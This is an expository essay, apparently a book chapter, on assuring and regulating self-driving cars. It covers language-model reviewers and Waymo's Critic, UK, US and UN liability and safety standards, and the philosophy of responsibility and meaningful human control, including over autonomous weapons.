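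A language model may also review the finished safety case. Safety cases can run to hundreds of pages, so checking them is tedious and error-prone. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules and used them to write the model's instructions. Such a reviewer should be good at finding claims that have no supporting evidence. Judging whether 30 hidden pedestrians are enough is much harder, because the answer depends on the streets where the car will drive.

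### When the assessor shares the blind spot

Two assessors are most useful when they miss different things. One way to estimate how many hazards both have missed comes from biologists, who count animals by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose engineers list 80 hazards, a language model lists 75 and 60 appear on both lists. If each finds hazards independently, the estimated total is:

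80 × 75 / 60 = 100

The two lists together contain 95 different hazards, so about five are probably missing. Suppose instead that 72 hazards appear on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 83, which is also the number of different hazards on the lists, so the analysis looks complete. But the lists may overlap so much because the model learned from hazard analyses like the engineers' own and overlooks the same things they do. If there are actually 100 hazards, 17 are missing. Close agreement between a model and human experts could therefore mean either that both found most of the hazards or that both missed the same ones.

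Waymo adapts one foundation model into large "teacher" models for its driving system, simulator and Critic, then trains smaller "student" models from them, so all three could share a blind spot. If the foundation model is weak on partly hidden children, the driving system might detect a child too late, the simulator might rarely generate such a child, and the Critic might not flag the car's speed as unsafe. Their agreement would then be weak evidence of safety. Taking a majority vote over several runs of the same model would help with random mistakes but not with this shared one.

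Waymo has several ways to reduce the risk. When a Critic reviews a recording, it can use what happened next, so it may detect a child who was still hidden when the car had to choose its speed. The cars also have a separate safety layer that checks planned paths against physical limits and traffic laws, though this layer uses AI too. Waymo uses feedback from passengers and local communities as well, and a passenger may complain about an alarming pass even if the software flagged nothing. These measures don't prove that the blind spots are gone, and Waymo has not published how often its Critic misses what people notice.

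### Decisions that stay with people

In Waymo's published process, people make the most consequential decisions. The owners of the criteria propose targets, and the Safety Board approves the targets and each release. The company says it adds expert human judgement to its measurements before every deployment. UL 4600 also calls for an independent assessor to examine the case. Language models can suggest defeaters, but Gohar and Lutz let analysts decide what to do about them.

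Two reasons support this division besides the models' present error rates. Whether a risk is tolerable depends on what people are willing to accept, which no amount of driving data can show. And whoever accepts a remaining doubt should be a person others can question about it afterwards.

A person can keep the final decision and still lose much of the judgement behind it. If the simulator chooses the scenes, the Critic selects the events and a language model summarises the results, the Safety Board may never see the case of a hidden pedestrian that should have stopped the release. Its members would then be much like Bainbridge's plant operators, who could ask only whether the computer's decisions looked acceptable. They can avoid this by having people select some of the recordings at random and by reading a few of the original cases alongside the summaries. They should also keep some tests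 out of the training of both the car and its Critic.

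## Legal standards for machine drivers and responsibility for their decisions

Waymo decides for itself when a software release is ready, but governments have begun to write their own standards for driverless cars and to decide who is responsible for the cars' mistakes. Some of the most important rules had not taken effect by November 2026.

### The careful and competent driver

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary may authorise a car to drive itself only if it can do so "safely and legally". A statement of safety principles will guide the decision. The Act sets two aims for that statement: authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and Great Britain's roads should be safer with the cars than without them.

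A fleet of automated vehicles can make the roads safer overall without driving as well as a careful and competent human, and the reverse is also possible. Mediocre machines would make the roads safer if they replaced enough drunk and exhausted drivers, who bring down the human average. A careful and competent driver is sober, rested and attentive, and so sets a higher standard than that average. A fleet of excellent automated drivers could still make the roads more dangerous overall if it drew passengers off buses and added thousands of cars to the traffic.

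The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, describes how the standard came about. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, proposed three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about the standard. When an earlier government proposed the first option, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

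The draft adopts that option and sets the level at "equivalent", although the Act also allows a higher one. The department argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that requiring one would go beyond the United Nations rules and delay cars that could save lives. The ten principles describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, driving predictably and following traffic law and the Highway Code. The department rejected a numerical target because early British fleets will be too small to test one, and because crash statistics become available only after the secretary has authorised the cars.

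Someone then has to judge whether driving is careful and competent. People who attended the government's workshops found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, and one suggestion was to use the advanced driving exam as a benchmark. Similarly, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, counts drivers as careful and competent in its assessments if they drive well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

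### Passing a stopped vehicle across a solid line

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a lorry that has broken down just before a bend. A solid white line separates the lanes. The Highway Code lets a driver cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle, provided it is necessary and the road is clear. The car therefore has to judge whether the lorry has broken down or is waiting in a queue, and how much clear road it needs to pass.

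If the car spends six seconds in the opposite lane and travels 30 metres, an oncoming vehicle at 40 mph will cover about 107 metres in that time. The car therefore needs to see at least 137 metres of clear road, plus a margin, before it pulls out. If the bend limits its view to 100 metres, a careful driver waits or edges out to see further. A competent driver also gets past eventually, so a car that waited behind the lorry indefinitely would fall short of the standard too.

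A standard based on averages could miss bad judgement here. In an invented example, a fleet makes 100,000 such passes a year. In 1,000 of them it pulls out without a good enough view, and five of those end in an injury. If the fleet has 200 injury crashes a year where human drivers would have had 1,000, it is 80% safer than they are, and the five crashes barely affect the figure. Yet a court would probably blame a human driver who did what the car did in each of those five. Koopman and Widen therefore treat avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people as separate requirements from reducing total risk.

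The Act counts a car as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low, which allows for an occasional misreading of a line the car must not cross. It is harder to excuse a car designed to cross the line whenever the calculated risk is small, regardless of the rule. If a country's traffic law had no exception for passing stationary vehicles, a company would have to choose between letting its cars block the road and designing them to break the law.

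The trade association techUK supports the draft standard in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, but wants regulators to apply the principles flexibly and in context. Flexibility would help with the lorry, though it could excuse impatient driving by an automated car. Clinch and Chamberlayne, lawyers at Stewarts, want stronger wording. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, they object that a duty to "be considerate around" vulnerable road users sounds weaker than a duty to drive carefully and competently.

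A UK paper listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes two ways in which manufacturers might apply the standard. The first compares the car with a model of a reference driver. For example, engineers would calculate how much clear road an attentive person needs before pulling out, then check that the car requires at least as much. The second assesses the car's behaviour as a driving examiner would, such as whether it checks its view and signals before pulling out. The first method gives a number that anyone can check, but someone has to choose the model. An examiner could notice clumsy driving that the model doesn't cover, although two examiners might disagree.

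### A duty of care for the computer driver

Even when an automated vehicle has been authorised, anyone it injures needs a way to claim compensation. *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, by Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen, proposes that courts treat the driving system as a "computer driver". A court or jury could find the computer driver negligent whenever it took less care than an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have taken in similar circumstances. Because the computer driver is a legal fiction and has no money, the manufacturer would pay the compensation.

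Koopman's *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) proposes using negligence for everyday crashes and keeping product liability, which covers harm from defective products, for its more usual role. Suppose a robotaxi pulls out around a lorry without a clear enough view of the road and injures a motorcyclist. Under this proposal, the motorcyclist has to show that an attentive driver would have waited. Under US product liability, the motorcyclist would usually have to show that the design was defective. Experts might have to examine the software, which would cost more than the damages for a broken arm.

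The legal fiction that driving software is a driver also has a constitutional purpose in the United States. The federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers, but driving software is arguably both equipment and driver. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, argue that calling it a driver keeps responsibility for liability rules with the states.

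*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, by Widen and Koopman, proposes fixed rules for who is responsible when control passes between the computer and a person. It distinguishes four modes: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. During part of a takeover, the law would not allow a finding that the person's negligence contributed to a crash. If that period were ten seconds, a driver who took the wheel four seconds before hitting a lorry would not share the blame. Such a rule fits the experiments in which people took over quickly but had not necessarily understood the situation.

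One objection is that people and machines are good at different things. A car with lidar might detect the motorcyclist sooner than any person could, yet the proposal would only require it to match a person. That is a weakness, although a victim could still argue that the design was defective. The proposal works better in the opposite case, when a car misreads a scene that any attentive driver would have read correctly, because a jury can recognise that failure without understanding its cause.

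Another objection is that the duty would penalise companies whose cars prevent crashes. If human drivers would have caused 100 negligent crashes over some distance and a fleet causes 20, the company pays for those 20 and gets no reward for preventing the other 80. But human drivers get no credit for the crashes they avoid either, and the company already benefits because a safer fleet leaves it fewer crashes to pay for.

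Some legal scholars would apply negligence to suppliers only after the suppliers showed that their machines were safer than a reasonable person. Until then, suppliers would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Eventually, these scholars would also judge human drivers against the machines. This approach gives suppliers a strong reason to improve their machines, but a person could then be negligent merely for having human reaction times.

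Pedestrians may also change their behaviour. Someone who recognises a robotaxi might step out in front of it, expecting it to stop. A court would have to decide, without much precedent, whether that was careless and how much the expectation should count.

The proposal seems most convincing for ordinary crashes that resemble those human drivers cause. It does little about dangerous driving that injures nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus, so regulators still have to deal with that.

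### Who answers under each set of rules

The table compares the main duties as they stood in November 2026.

| | UK Act | California | US federal rules | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer or developer | A named entity answers for how the car drives | Needs state permits; police can send it notices of traffic violations | Certifies its own vehicles and recalls defective ones | Needs approval, a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service |
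| Operator | Needs a licence for journeys with nobody in charge | Must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds | Must report crashes | Mostly a matter for national law |
| Person in the vehicle | Generally immune from driving offences while the system drives, but must take over on request | Counts as the operator if in the driver's seat | Mostly a matter for state law | Must be available to take over if the feature relies on a fallback user |
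| Remote worker | The licensed operator answers for oversight | Must be able to immobilise the car or have it moved | Voluntary guidance in preparation | Not yet covered |
| Status | Passed, but not yet in use to authorise cars | In force | In force, with no regulation specific to driving systems | Expected in force in January 2027 |

The UK Act divides the duties most clearly. The authorised self-driving entity, which may be the manufacturer or the developer, is responsible for how the car drives. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* notes that a public register must identify this entity for every authorised vehicle. The "user-in-charge", a person seated in position to take control, commits no offence through how the car drives itself, but this immunity has exceptions, such as using a car in a dangerous state. A car that travels without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed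 operator.

Investigators still have to work out how these categories apply to a particular failure. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* describes a lorry that returns to its depot with a sensor covered in mud and leaves again at 5 a.m. without anyone checking it. If it then fails to detect another vehicle, investigators would examine both the driving system and the people who let the lorry out. The entity might have designed a system that failed to recognise its own blocked sensor, and the fleet operator might have had no procedure for cleaning it.

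None of this protects anyone on British roads yet, because the secretary cannot authorise a car until the safety principles take effect. The consultation opened on 17 June 2026 and had closed by October. According to techUK, the department still had to analyse the responses and get Parliament's approval, and would probably consult on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year. A separate permit scheme for automated passenger services came before Parliament in April (Department for Transport, *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026).

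Uber and Wayve began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026 with a safety driver at the wheel. A 2018 British law requires insurers to pay when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim does not have to prove negligence. But the law applies only if nobody needs to monitor the car. According to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), the safety driver's presence seems to rule out that protection entirely. A victim might then have to prove that the driver or a company was at fault, which could make compensation harder to obtain.

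California's DMV can restrict a company's permit, as its freeway ban on Waymo showed. Since July 2026, police have also been able to notify the manufacturer when one of its cars breaks a traffic law while operating without a driver. The notice carries no fine but gives the DMV evidence. State law defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody sits there, whoever causes the technology to engage. Read literally, this definition might include a passenger who presses a button to start the ride, so sending notices of violations to the manufacturer is a sensible correction.

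Federal law focuses on the vehicle. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reported in March that no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving systems. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority and replace many state rules. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and plans chapters on safety cases, work zones and remote assistance. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists an NHTSA paper with a comment deadline of July 2027.

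The United Nations has two new texts on driverless vehicles because countries belong to two different agreements. Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale, as in Europe. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the UN's vehicle forum had approved both texts. But the United Nations (2026) notified countries on 30 July that Regulation No. 185 would count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties objected. That matches the January 2027 date a UN official gave in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

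Both texts rely heavily on the manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but Sidley notes that it sets no quantitative requirement, so an official has to judge the evidence. Countries also keep considerable freedom. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), a country that decides it cannot incorporate the global text must explain why in writing. Sidley's lawyers think the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own rules.

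The largest omission in these standards is remote workers. In October 2026 the UK was still proposing categories for them to the UN working group. These categories would separate advising a car from driving it or disabling it remotely. The group was also discussing the fallback user, the person expected to take over from the car. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European safety council proposed that a car bring itself to a minimal risk condition if the user is not suitably engaged when the time for taking over runs out. A manufacturer could then not treat the user's failure to respond as ending the manufacturer's responsibility.

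### Decisions that nobody foresaw

The law can make a company pay for harm caused by a machine, but some philosophers doubt whether anyone deserves the blame. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough. The maker or operator of a conventional machine can do this, but nobody can fully predict a machine that learns, and blaming the machine itself makes little sense. Matthias concluded that society must either do without such machines or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility do not fill.

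In the lorry example, neither the passenger nor any engineer chose to pull out before the bend. If blame requires that somebody foresaw the machine's decision and could have prevented it, there may be nobody to blame.

The usual reply is that organisations already answer for harms that no individual foresaw. A drug company can't predict which patients will have a bad reaction, but it can estimate how many will. It then decides how much to test the drug and whether to sell it. A robotaxi company likewise decides how thoroughly to test overtaking near bends and whether to allow it at all. Courts and regulators can judge those decisions by familiar standards of corporate care, without a new theory of machine responsibility.

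Shared software makes failures easier to foresee, because a company can learn from one car how thousands of others may behave. Perhaps nobody foresaw the first time a Waymo car entered a closed freeway lane, but after several clusters of such incidents, another was hardly surprising.

Holding companies responsible has limits. A company can treat a fine as a cost of business, and the people who made the important choices may have left. Responsibility can also become unclear when several companies are involved. A British proposal in the October UN papers, on approving a driving system separately from the car, would let a supplier obtain approval for a system that several carmakers then install. The proposal itself warns of unclear legal responsibility. And if every organisation took reasonable care, there may be no one to blame for a tragic outcome, as can also happen when a careful human driver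 hits a child who runs into the road.

The greater practical difficulty is finding out whether the company was careless. Japan has told the UN group that end-to-end systems make it hard to reproduce a decision or establish the cause of an accident. A regulator can require records of what a company tested and who approved the release, even if no one can explain the car's decision. The organisational reply therefore seems right about liability and corporate blame, but it depends on those records. It is less satisfying for a victim who wants a particular person to accept guilt.

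### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people are often too quick to blame someone for a failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control. She compares this person, usually the nearest human operator, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

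After the Tempe crash, Arizona prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged its test operator. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She had neglected her job, but the case shows how criminal liability can fall on one person even when accident investigators have also criticised the company's safety decisions.

The UK's immunity for a user-in-charge partly protects against this, but it could fail at the moment of takeover, when the person becomes responsible again and a crash may already be unavoidable. The fixed grace period that Widen and Koopman propose would help, although a long one also leaves more of the burden on the car.

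A remote worker's position offers less protection than it may appear to. The worker who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin did not choose the question, the camera views or the number of workers needed to confirm a "no". Disciplining the worker might be fair but leave the next request unchanged. If investigators stop at the worker's mistake, they will overlook the choices that made it dangerous.

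### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) tried to specify what people need to remain responsible. Campaigners and diplomats had called for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons without agreeing on what it meant. The philosophers proposed two conditions for it that also apply to other machines, including self-driving cars.

The first condition, which they call tracking, is that a system's behaviour should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. A solid line before a bend exists because drivers cannot see what is coming. A car meets the condition if it waits when its view is short and crosses when the road is clear. A car that crosses because an empty lane usually followed a stopped lorry in its training data may behave the same way on most days, but it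 is responding to that pattern rather than to how much of the road it can see.

The other condition, tracing, is that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects. A member of a company's safety board could be that person, but a manager who signed the release without understanding it could not, even if the documents clearly named them.

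By this account, a person with a brake pedal can still lack meaningful control, as when a supervisor cannot understand a danger in time to prevent it. A car with nobody aboard could be under meaningful control if it responds to the right reasons and a knowledgeable person is responsible for it. The theory is therefore more useful for robotaxis than a rule that a person must always be able to intervene.

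But tracking does not settle whose reasons prevail when they conflict. The passenger may want to pass the lorry quickly, while the motorcyclist around the bend would want the car to wait, and the company may care about both and about its costs. Tracking is also difficult to test, because engineers can observe that a car waited but cannot easily establish why. Tracing adds a safeguard against moral crumple zones only if the person has enough power to change or stop the system. Without that power, someone who understands the danger but cannot delay a release could easily be blamed for the harm.

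### Human judgement over weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons and requires that their design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the directive in 2012 and kept that requirement in the January 2023 revision, the version described here.

The phrase does not require a person to approve each target. The directive permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that "appropriate" is a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the circumstances. It added that people can exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

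The directive still requires developers to test weapons under realistic conditions and design controls that trained operators can understand. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or request further instructions. Those who authorise or operate it must comply with the law of war. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some categories, such as operator-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against missile attacks, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

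An operator might switch on a ship's anti-missile gun for ten minutes, in one sector of open sea, knowing that no civilian aircraft are nearby. The gun then selects its own targets because a person would be too slow. The operator has judged the situation in advance, much as engineers and regulators do when they define an operational design domain, and that judgement is likely to remain sound for ten minutes.

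A commander might release a drone to search 100 square kilometres for armoured vehicles over six hours. The commander may have known where the civilians were at the start but cannot know where they will be five hours later. The drone has to distinguish a military vehicle from a bus full of refugees. The directive's limits on time and area apply to the drone too, but it sets no maximum for either, so whether the level of human judgement is appropriate depends on what the reviewers and the commander will accept.

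The British driving standard is also vague, but unlike "appropriate", it compares the car with a person whom a court or driving examiner can imagine. The flexibility of "appropriate" is useful to a military that needs both the ship's gun and slower weapons, since an exact rule might fit one of them badly. But that flexibility also makes it hard for an outsider to show that any particular weapon fails the test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions would give a critic more specific grounds for objecting. A critic of the drone, for example, could question whether its targeting responds to the presence of civilians and whether the commander understood how it might behave six hours after launch.
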